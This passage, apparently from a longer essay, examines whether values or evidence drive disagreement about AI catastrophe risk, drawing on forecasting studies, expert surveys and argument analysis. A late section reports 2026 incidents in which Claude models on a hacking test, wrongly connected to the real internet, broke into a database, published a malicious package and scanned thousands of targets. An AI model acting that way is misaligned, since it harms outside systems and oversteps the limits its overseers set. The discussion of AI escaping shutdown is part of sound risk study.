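The effect could be strong. Suppose there are 500 concerned and 500 skeptical researchers, all equally able. If 20% of the concerned ones and 1% of the skeptical ones write a careful paper, a reader will find 100 careful papers on one side and 5 on the other, whichever side is right. The writer didn't conclude that the less motivated side is usually correct. For example, the more motivated side was right when it warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer.

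The forum's readers may have made the problem worse. According to the writer, a hostile magazine article about effective altruism drew several long replies, including one from Alexander, while a careful paper by the philosopher David Thorstad arguing against the idea of runaway machine intelligence got a few comments. One reader objected that good work on either side comes from people devoted to the truth, and that much early work on existential risk left its authors with less money and standing. That may explain who does the best work, but it doesn't explain why so many more people work on one side.

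The writer also expected companies to start funding skeptics once safety rules threatened their profits, and expected the resulting work to favor its funders. The campaign Johnston describes suggests something like this has begun. If so, readers may soon find more polished skeptical arguments without more reason to believe them.

This explanation weakens part of the reply. Yampolskiy treats ignorance of the literature as a cause of skepticism, but it can also be an effect. A person who finds the first few arguments unconvincing has little reason to read the rest, just as most people who dismiss astrology have never studied it. Even if people who know less of the literature are less concerned, that doesn't show which came first. A careless argument isn't good evidence of motivated reasoning either, since someone with no preference about the answer might also put little effort into rebutting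 a danger they don't believe in.

### What the reply achieves

The reply doesn't refute the original charge. If effective altruists' values have raised their estimates, those estimates are still biased even if faith in progress has lowered the skeptics' estimates. The reply is also closer to a concession than a rebuttal of the open-values thesis, because it implies that rankings on both sides depend partly on values.

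Opposite biases also don't cancel out. Suppose a concerned group puts the risk of extinction at 20%, a skeptical group puts it at 0.1%, and a listener learns that values tripled the first group's odds and cut the second group's odds to a third. The corrected estimates are 7.7% and 0.3%. These are still about 26 times apart and on opposite sides of the 1.25% break-even point, so the listener still has to find out which group reasoned better about AI.

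A reader who concludes that both groups would have held their views regardless of the evidence can give their testimony no weight, but can still examine Pinker's six steps and Alexander's trend in capabilities without knowing what either man hopes for.

The reply does succeed against critics who dismiss high estimates as ideology and then treat a very low one as neutral. An estimate of 0.1% needs reasons as much as an estimate of 10% does. The same standard applies to people worried about AI risk who treat skepticism as a condition to be cured. Yampolskiy, for example, ended his paper by suggesting interventions to reduce skepticism, at least among AI researchers.

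## What studies of expert disagreement found

People concerned about AI risk and people skeptical of it each suspect the other side of letting its values decide what it believes about AI. Researchers have examined the disagreement by having people from both sides argue for eight weeks, surveying AI experts, and analyzing arguments from hundreds of podcast interviews. The results are good evidence about the reasons people give for their views, but weaker evidence about why people find those reasons convincing.

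### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 skeptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results, which also appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates".

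Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Unlike Bostrom's definition, this one doesn't count a permanent failure to develop more advanced technology.

The organizers chose skeptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts, and two were experts in relevant fields. For the other side, the organizers looked for people likely to put the risk above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists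 who knew the subject.

| | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median estimate at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Median hours of work | 31 | 80 |

Because the organizers picked participants for their views, these medians don't show how common either view is. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, already took the risk seriously, and its staff helped choose the concerned participants and the skeptics' preparatory reading. If this influenced the result, it should have made the skeptics more concerned, but their views hardly changed.

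Participants argued on an online forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, in which each tried to summarize the other's view. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said one reason was that governments and the public were paying more attention to AI risk than they had expected, just after GPT-4 came out, which had little to do with the discussions. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

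Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the two sides had never understood each other. At the end of the project, they asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides. Each group described its opponents' case much as the opponents did, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause.

Skeptics often listed the need for caution about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones, as a strong argument for concern. The concerned participants seldom used this argument, which depends on a value judgment. They mostly argued that aligning AI is difficult, that progress is fast and that competition makes companies careless.

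It isn't unusual for opponents to still disagree at the end of a project like this. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the researchers surveyed said such a collaboration had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers. The 22 forecasters also had less reason to change their minds than scientists who run a new experiment together, because discussion alone gave them little new evidence about AI.

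### What would change their minds

The two sides may also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should converge as events prove one of them right. To test this, participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising, nearly all of which will have an answer by 2030.

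A useful crux has to make a difference to someone's estimate and also have an uncertain answer. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of being answered "yes". A "yes" would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is the person's current estimate:

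*20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% = 25%*

A consistent forecaster can't expect future evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average. If they did, they should change the estimate now. So a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%.

For the median concerned participant, the best question in the set was about as informative as the one in the example. By the organizers' measure, that is about 5% as informative as learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

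The question most likely to bring the two sides together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could work out how to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The table shows the answers of a typical pair of opponents, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake, a skeptic | Yael, who is concerned | Gap |
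|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers calculated that the answer would close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point, after weighting the two outcomes by how likely this pair thought each was. All of the narrowing would come from Yael becoming less worried if testers found nothing. If testers did find these abilities, the two would disagree more than before.

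Skeptics do take evidence into account. The median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if testers found these abilities. This possibility has little effect on the expected gap between the two groups because the median skeptic gave the finding only a 1% chance, compared with 25% for the median concerned participant.

General progress in AI would have little effect on either side's estimate of the danger, so both could be surprised by the same progress and still disagree. The median concerned participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel math problems by 2030, and the median skeptic gave it 20%. Based on their answers, if AI succeeded, the median estimate of the danger would be 20% among the concerned and 0.12% among skeptics, compared with about 24% and 0.10% if it did not.

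For each side, the most informative question due to be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median skeptic's would not change. Skeptics would change their estimates most if the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk rose to 5% or more.

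Following a trusted person's change of mind could be a sign of group loyalty, or it could be reasonable, since the change suggests that new evidence has appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute considers the second explanation more likely but acknowledges that its study couldn't separate the two. Even if that explanation is right, each side's choice of whom to trust still needs explaining.

### Disagreement about when

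The two sides agreed more about the long run. The concerned group gave a median probability of 88%, and the skeptics 90%, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100. They also gave similar probabilities that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, defined as extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

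| When AI causes severe harm | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. The concerned group expected most of the danger this century, while the skeptics expected it to be spread over the whole period. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

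The two groups nearly agreed on the total but differed widely on the worst outcomes. The median probability that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among the skeptics. But the skeptics gave a higher chance that human misuse of AI would greatly reduce well-being this century, at 4% compared with 2% for the concerned group. If a general faith in progress had produced the skeptics' low estimates of extinction, it should have lowered their estimate for misuse too.

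How much the timing of a disaster matters depends on a person's values. Someone who counts only people now alive has almost no reason to worry about a disaster in 2450. A longtermist would consider it just as bad as one in 2050, but might still leave most of the work to later generations, who will know more about the technology. Two skeptics could therefore agree on every number in the table and still give AI safety very different priority.

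Many of the skeptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. This skeptic thinks a catastrophe is less likely than concerned people do, but may well agree with them about how much priority it deserves.

All of these forecasts are fragile. Most research on forecasting accuracy covers questions resolved within about two years, but these participants were looking decades or centuries ahead. Some of their answers also changed a great deal when they thought for longer. In one hypothetical scenario, AI killed people in two incidents, the second worse than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise their estimate of existential risk to 37%. After about an hour on a similar version of the question,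 the median answer was 17%, lower than their original estimate.

### Whether ignorance explains skepticism

The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration had studied the arguments for concern, but many people who work on AI have not. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts what they believed and how well they knew the main ideas of AI safety.

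Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and 9%, or about ten people, were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship program that supported the survey. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages are not a reliable measure of what the whole profession thinks.

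Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers tended to fall into two patterns. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" agreed that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

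These patterns are tendencies and don't divide the respondents into two separate camps. Overall, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

People who knew less about AI safety also tended to be less worried. Many were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that self-protection and resources help with almost any goal, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The more familiar people were with it, the less they agreed that the risks are overstated. Field calls such links strong, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

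In another, seemingly more dramatic comparison, 15% of people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always just switch AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. But only about 26 respondents were familiar with the term, and about four of them agreed. If all ten safety researchers were among the 26 and none of them agreed, then four of the other 16 did, or 25%. In that case, more than a third of the difference came from including the safety researchers.

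Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. Skepticism could also keep people from learning about the research, since those who think the danger is imaginary have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Or the two could have a common cause, as when a student who is already worried about AI joins a safety fellowship, where they learn the terms and make friends who share the worry.

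The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts, such as Markov random fields, a standard type of statistical model. A skeptic could therefore argue that if unfamiliarity with safety research explains skepticism, unfamiliarity with machine learning might explain concern. Correlation alone doesn't establish either explanation.

One part of the survey could have shown cause and effect, because Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor existential risk. Afterwards, people were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The test was also weak, because only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each reading,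 and nobody had to read for more than five minutes.

The adversarial collaboration tested the effect of exposure to the arguments over a much longer period. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours, and the group's median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. This makes ignorance an unlikely explanation for the views of careful skeptics. Ignorance could still explain some of the views of researchers who have never looked into the subject, especially as the organizers had chosen skeptics who had remained skeptical after one tournament.

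The survey also found a link between what respondents wanted and what they believed. Those who wanted superhuman AI soon gave the claim that people can always switch AI off an average rating of 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built. The distortion thesis predicts this pattern, because people who want a technology would persuade themselves that it is controllable. But unbiased respondents would show the same pattern, since anyone who thinks AI is easy to control has less reason to delay it.

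### Taking arguments apart

Koçak and colleagues studied arguments that people had made without any researcher prompting them. They used language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long interview show, had said about AI in episodes from 2018 to March 2026. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. The main steps were:

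1. Summarize what each guest said about the effects of AI.
2. List the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated premises that the argument needed, and label each premise as factual, causal, definitional, evaluative or a forecast.
3. Pair every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one, and ask whether the same person could hold both.
4. Where nobody could, find the premises that conflict, and mark a conflict as a "root" if it doesn't depend on any of the others.

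In the comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, one root of the disagreement was whether superhuman AI will arrive gradually. They also disagreed about whether developers can make AI safe by adding safeguards as they go, but the models didn't classify this as a root because it would disappear if the two men agreed about how gradual progress will be.

Pairing each of the 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of the 106 pessimistic ones gave 9,222 pairs, of which 40 were removed because both conclusions came from the same person. The models classified 7,526 of the remaining 9,182 pairs, or 82%, as contradictory.

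Counting the conflicts by type isn't enough to show what people disagree about. Guests on a technology podcast mention many facts, so some of their disagreements will be factual simply because they had so many chances for one. Koçak and colleagues therefore compared each type's share of root disagreements with its share of all the premises in the same arguments.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
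|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. Forecasts caused more than twice as many root disagreements as their share of the premises would predict, and evaluations caused about a third fewer. The shortfall for evaluations was 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 7.9. The researchers calculated this interval by repeatedly resampling the conclusions rather than the pairs. A pessimist who said a lot can appear in dozens of pairs, so treating each pair as independent would have made the result look much more certain than it is.

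Optimists and pessimists also used a similar mix of premises when they discussed the same topic. The pessimists made no more value judgments than the optimists, whereas they should have made more if concern about AI depended openly on values and skepticism depended on evidence.

The method does seem able to detect disputes about values. When guests discussed whether AI companions are good for people, about a third of their disagreements were evaluative, compared with the quarter that the mix of premises would predict. One guest argued that AI can reduce loneliness, and another didn't dispute this but considered human company better. But there were few arguments on this topic, so the difference could be due to chance.

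Two doctoral students checked the models' work on 30 of the summaries by extracting the arguments themselves and then reviewing the models' output. They found nothing invented and accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation. An earlier version had done worse, with at least one student only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains. The students checked only the extraction of arguments from summaries. In later steps, the models classified which premises conflicted and which conflicts were roots, and the 11.1% figure depends on those unchecked results.

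Unstated values are the hardest part because the models had to fill them in, probably with something uncontroversial, such as the view that human extinction would be bad. If a model does this for both sides, it will show agreement even where one guest cares mainly about people now alive and the other about trillions of possible descendants.

The 11.1% figure may also overstate the share of root disagreements that are moral. Marc Andreessen told Fridman that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and the models labeled this premise evaluative, although it concerns standards of evidence rather than morality.

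### Why hidden motives could leave the same record

Koçak and colleagues note that their results agree with those of the adversarial collaboration, where opponents had two months to raise any differences in values. But the organizers had asked participants how probable a catastrophe was, not how much priority it deserved. Ben and Carla, who both put the risk at 0.1% but count different numbers of people, would have given the same answer and joined the same side, so the project could not have detected their difference. The lack of moral disagreement is therefore almost no evidence against the open-values thesis, which is about rankings.

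It bears more directly on the distortion thesis, but it isn't strong evidence against that thesis either. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning implies that a researcher who wants AI to be safe won't give that wish as a reason. They will say that progress will be gradual and that engineers will fix problems as they arise, and the models will contain a forecast and a causal claim. Likewise, someone who wants their warnings to matter will talk about how hard alignment is.

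Suppose a study like these would find few stated disagreements about values 80% of the time if values had distorted people's estimates, and 90% of the time if they hadn't. The likelihood ratio for distortion is then 80 ÷ 90, or 0.89, so finding few such disagreements would lower a reader's probability of distortion from 50% to 47%.

Rosenberg and colleagues write that the lack of convergence raises the question of how much beliefs depend on explicit arguments and how much on worldviews that are hard to put into words, or on motives unrelated to the truth. Koçak and colleagues state that they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do, and that what people say may differ from the private reasoning behind their opinions.

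The evidence is much stronger against a cruder version of the ideology claim, which holds that the two sides agree about what AI will do and differ only in how much they care about posthumans or the distant future. The two sides gave probabilities of 20% and 0.12% for the same event, so they disagree about what AI will do.

### Worldviews that are not moral views

The last explanation Rosenberg and colleagues considered was that the two sides have different worldviews. They use the word to mean assumptions about how the world usually changes, which past events AI resembles, and what kinds of argument people can trust, not moral views.

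The skeptics tended to assume that big changes take a long time and that the future seldom follows anyone's theory. The concerned participants thought AI was too unusual for past rates of change to be a good guide. They were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas many skeptics wanted to see a real system do something dangerous first.

One participant pointed out that the two sides set up the calculation differently. Skeptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people listed the things that must go right for it to survive. This choice can produce very different estimates from people who use the same method and are equally unsure about every step. If both list four steps and give each a 50% chance, the skeptic gets a 6% risk of extinction, while the concerned person gets a 6% chance of survival, and so a 94% risk.

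Trust in theory can have a similar effect. Suppose Petra and Quinn read an argument which, if sound, means there is a 40% chance that AI will kill everyone, and they see no other reason to expect this. Petra thinks such arguments are sound half the time, so she puts the risk at 20%. Quinn thinks one in a hundred is sound, so he or she puts the risk at 0.4%. They may care equally about everyone alive and everyone yet to be born. They disagree partly about a question of fact, which is how often arguments like this have turned out to be right.

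In all three studies, participants disagreed about what kind of thing AI is, and people with the same moral values could take either side. Many skeptics in the adversarial collaboration expected AI to remain a tool, and Field's less worried respondents also saw it as a tool. In the podcast interviews, optimists argued that people design AI and so can leave out any drive to dominate, while pessimists argued that dangerous goals could emerge without anyone intending them.

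A worldview of this sort could still count as an ideology in the descriptive sense, but it would count as one in the critical sense only if people kept it because it served their interests or needs. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know what caused the difference, but suggest a mixture of knowledge of AI, professional training, personality and social incentives. Training plausibly contributed. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-run questions, where assuming slow change usually makes forecasts more accurate, while safety researchers spend their careers on arguments about systems that don't exist yet.

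Values could also affect how much proof people demand. Someone who fears missing a real catastrophe more than raising a false alarm may accept a theoretical argument that they would otherwise reject. If Petra trusts such arguments for that reason, her 20% is partly a value judgment, even though she would sincerely say that she and Quinn disagree about the evidence.

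## Tests that could tell value-driven from evidence-driven belief

Even a sincere explanation like Petra's can't show whether values have affected an estimate. A better test would measure something that values and evidence affect differently, such as which forecasts come true or how people respond to news they don't want to hear.

A belief is evidence-driven to the extent that different evidence would have changed it, and value-driven to the extent that the person would have held it anyway. Most beliefs about AI are probably a mixture of the two. The tests in the table apply equally to high and low estimates of AI risk.

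| Test | What to expect if values drive belief | What to expect if evidence drives belief |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Forecasting errors lean toward what people want to be true | The best forecasters reach similar estimates of the risk |
| Updating | Estimates stay where they are, or move only on welcome news | Estimates move as people said in advance they would |
| Spread | Few people outside the group with those values share the belief | People with many different values come to share it |
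| Crossed cases | People with the same values give similar estimates | Estimates depend on what people know, whatever their values |
| Reversed results | People find more faults in a study when they dislike its result | People judge a study in the same way whichever result it has |

### Who foresaw the progress in AI

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The adversarial collaboration later drew its skeptics from this tournament. By 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

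Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to four things AI later achieved: a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 and high scores on three standard tests.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
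| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts' probability for the olympiad result was 3.7 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios for all four achievements gives about 65, but that overstates the experts' advantage, because all four reflect the same fact, that language models improved faster than expected.

A general habit of expecting slow change explains superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress better than a wish for AI to stall, though such a wish would have led to similar errors. Superforecasters also expected less change than experts did on the tournament's climate questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the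 true figure was 0.01 million. Expecting less change made superforecasters more wrong than experts about AI and less wrong about green technology.

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In 2025, the median expert in a new survey panel predicted that AI would score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. AI reached 94% in September 2026. On a test of difficult programming problems, the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. GPT-5.2 solved only five of 15 problems, so the exact percentage means little, but the forecast was plainly too low.

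*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organization in the effective altruism movement, so he isn't a neutral judge. But most of the forecasts are on record, and he criticizes his own. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027, and he now calls that estimate "woefully off".

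The leaders' forecasting record weakens the claim that their statements about AI's power were mere advertising. It has much less bearing on their warnings, because they forecast what AI would be able to do and how much it would earn, not whether it would kill anyone.

The institute found that tournament participants' accuracy on short-run questions had close to zero correlation with their beliefs about long-run risks, so the most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried than the rest. If skill at short-run questions carried over to long-run ones, the best forecasters should have moved toward a common estimate of the risk, and they hadn't. But the accuracy scores were based on only 38 questions and combined subjects as different as hydrogen prices and bioweapons. Neither side can use the result to claim that better forecasters share its view.

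Skill at predicting technology may not carry over to predicting catastrophes. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that people with excellent records on AI mostly earned them on technical questions. *What 2026 Looks Like*, written by Daniel Kokotajlo in 2021, is one of the best-known successes. It correctly predicted chatbots that reason in writing and then act as agents, but most of its predictions about politics and culture failed. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on how governments and companies respond to danger, which is a political question. A good record on technical questions therefore supports a person's estimate of when powerful AI will arrive more than their estimate of what happens next.

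More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Whether people move when events do

People who follow the evidence can make bad forecasts, but they should correct them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel can be used to check whether forecasters do this, because it surveys the same people about once a month. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10.

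| Average forecast | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more than experts had, also revised their forecasts more, and the gap between the two groups fell by more than half. On some questions superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, is 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. Superforecasters with a fixed belief that the world changes slowly would not have made these revisions. However, about three-quarters of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one point of their first answer, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

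These changes concern AI's importance, and someone can expect AI to matter as much as electricity without expecting it to kill anyone. To test whether people update their beliefs about danger, researchers need to know in advance which events should change those beliefs. The cruxes from the adversarial collaboration identify such events.

The most useful crux was whether testers would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If they did, the median skeptic would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, which implies that they consider this finding ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. This likelihood ratio is about 1.5 for Yael, who is concerned and would go from 22.9% to 30.5%, and only 1.1 for Blake, a skeptic who would go from 0.2% to 0.22%.

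An observer can check their later estimates against these numbers. If testers find the abilities and the median skeptic stays at 0.1%, that would suggest that something other than evidence is keeping the estimate low. If 2030 ends without such a finding and Yael is still at 22.9%, although she said she would fall to 19.4%, that would suggest that something other than evidence is keeping hers high. Blake said his estimate would hardly move, so little change from him would not raise the same suspicion.

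Progress in mathematics shows why these advance statements matter. AI has solved hundreds of open problems since the participants made their forecasts in 2023. The skeptics had expected this more than the concerned group had, and had said it would barely affect their estimates of the danger, so it would be a mistake to treat their indifference now as denial. The concerned group's answers implied that their median estimate would be slightly lower if AI solved such problems than if it didn't. A concerned person who now treats the mathematics as strong evidence of danger is therefore departing further from what their group said in 2023 than a skeptic who ignores it.

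### The break-ins of 2026

Other events of 2026 were closer to the crux about escaping control. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems on their own, and Anthropic began checking its own records two days later. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic reported on July 30. One Claude model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

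Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, which happened in January but was not found until August. In all four, Claude was taking a test of its hacking skills without the safeguards that released models have. The instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected the test to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to conceal their actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already blamed a security failure and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

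The incidents don't settle the crux, because breaking into a database is at most a step toward surviving outside a laboratory while people try to shut the system down. But many skeptics in the adversarial collaboration had said they wanted to see a real system do something dangerous before they relied on theory, and several systems now have. A skeptic who follows the evidence should give this some weight, even if very little, while one whose belief is value-driven will keep asking for a worse incident.

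People concerned about AI risk could fail the same test by looking only at the four incidents. After finding the fourth, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no other case as serious. Most of those runs probably gave the model no way to reach the outside world, so a skeptic would also be wrong to conclude that serious misbehavior happens about once in 120 million runs. The total number of transcripts doesn't show how often models attacked real systems when they had a chance to, which is the useful figure. Anthropic also used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so the result depends partly on how well Claude detects its own misconduct.

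A lack of reported incidents is good evidence of safety only if someone has searched carefully for them. For about seven months after the January incident, anyone who said that no Claude model had broken into a real company would have been wrong without knowing it.

Nobody can yet say which side updated properly, because the best forecasts were made before Anthropic's first disclosure. The 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration gave theirs in 2023, and the panel's survey on catastrophic risk closed on June 10, 2026, seven weeks before the disclosure. Asking the same people the same questions again would take little effort and would show whether either side had changed its forecasts.

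Even then, people can disagree about how much a belief should change. Careless testing could produce break-ins like these whether or not a catastrophe is coming, in which case they would be little evidence either way (a likelihood ratio close to 1). A model that carries on after encountering signs that its targets are real may be stronger evidence. People who didn't say beforehand how much such an event would count can now choose the interpretation that suits them.

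### How far the concern has spread

If only effective altruists expected an AI catastrophe, it would be reasonable to suspect that their values were responsible. The best check is a panel whose organizers tried to recruit experts whom governments would consult about AI, whatever their views. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organizers invited highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. At least one of the first three surveys was completed by 339 experts. Some came from the Future of Life Institute, and others from AI Now and Data & Society, which concentrate on AI's present effects.

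In the 2026 survey on catastrophe, the median expert gave a 5% chance that by 2100 AI would cause a disaster killing more than a tenth of humanity. The figure was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The panel also asked about much smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put this at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, while members of the public said 35%. Superforecasters are also the most likely to expect AI to be good for the United States, with 70% expecting this, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. If hope for AI kept people from expecting such disasters, the most hopeful group shouldn't have given the highest probability.

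Effective altruists were more willing than others to join the panel. They made up 14% of the people the organizers first planned to invite but 28% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues defined affiliation broadly, counting anyone who works on AI safety or whose employer has received money from the movement. When they adjusted the weights so that affiliated experts counted for about 12% of the panel, the overall results hardly changed.

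This is useful evidence that the movement's members don't differ greatly from other experts, but the check could easily miss a moderate difference. If members' answers were ten points higher than everyone else's, reducing their share of the group by 16 percentage points would change the average by only 1.6 points. The check also covered only the first three surveys, which asked about AI's progress and use but not about catastrophe.

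A worst-case calculation shows how far affiliation could have affected the catastrophe forecast. Suppose that 28% of the panel were affiliated and that all of them gave higher numbers than every other expert. The panel's median of 5% would then be at the 69th percentile of the unaffiliated experts (50 ÷ 72). The unaffiliated experts' own median would be lower than 5%, perhaps much lower, but about three in ten of them would still give at least 5%. Even in this extreme case, concern would extend well beyond the movement, and weighting the answers as before would make the effect smaller. The institute knows who is affiliated, so it could answer the question directly by publishing the two groups' forecasts separately.

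Open Philanthropy helped pay for the panel, so critics who distrust the donor may also distrust the results. The panel offers prizes for accuracy, and its scoring rules reward participants for reporting what they think, which discourages them from using a forecast to make a political point. But this works only for questions that will be answered while the prizes are on offer, which rules out forecasts for 2100.

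AI systems are another group of forecasters from outside the movement. In July 2026, one of them matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's standard test. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that four leading models gave a median 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, using the same threshold of a tenth of humanity, compared with the experts' earlier 2%. Anthropic's Opus 5 gave the lowest forecast, 1.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the highest, 7.5%. If models simply repeated their makers' public attitudes, Anthropic's model would probably not have given the lowest forecast.

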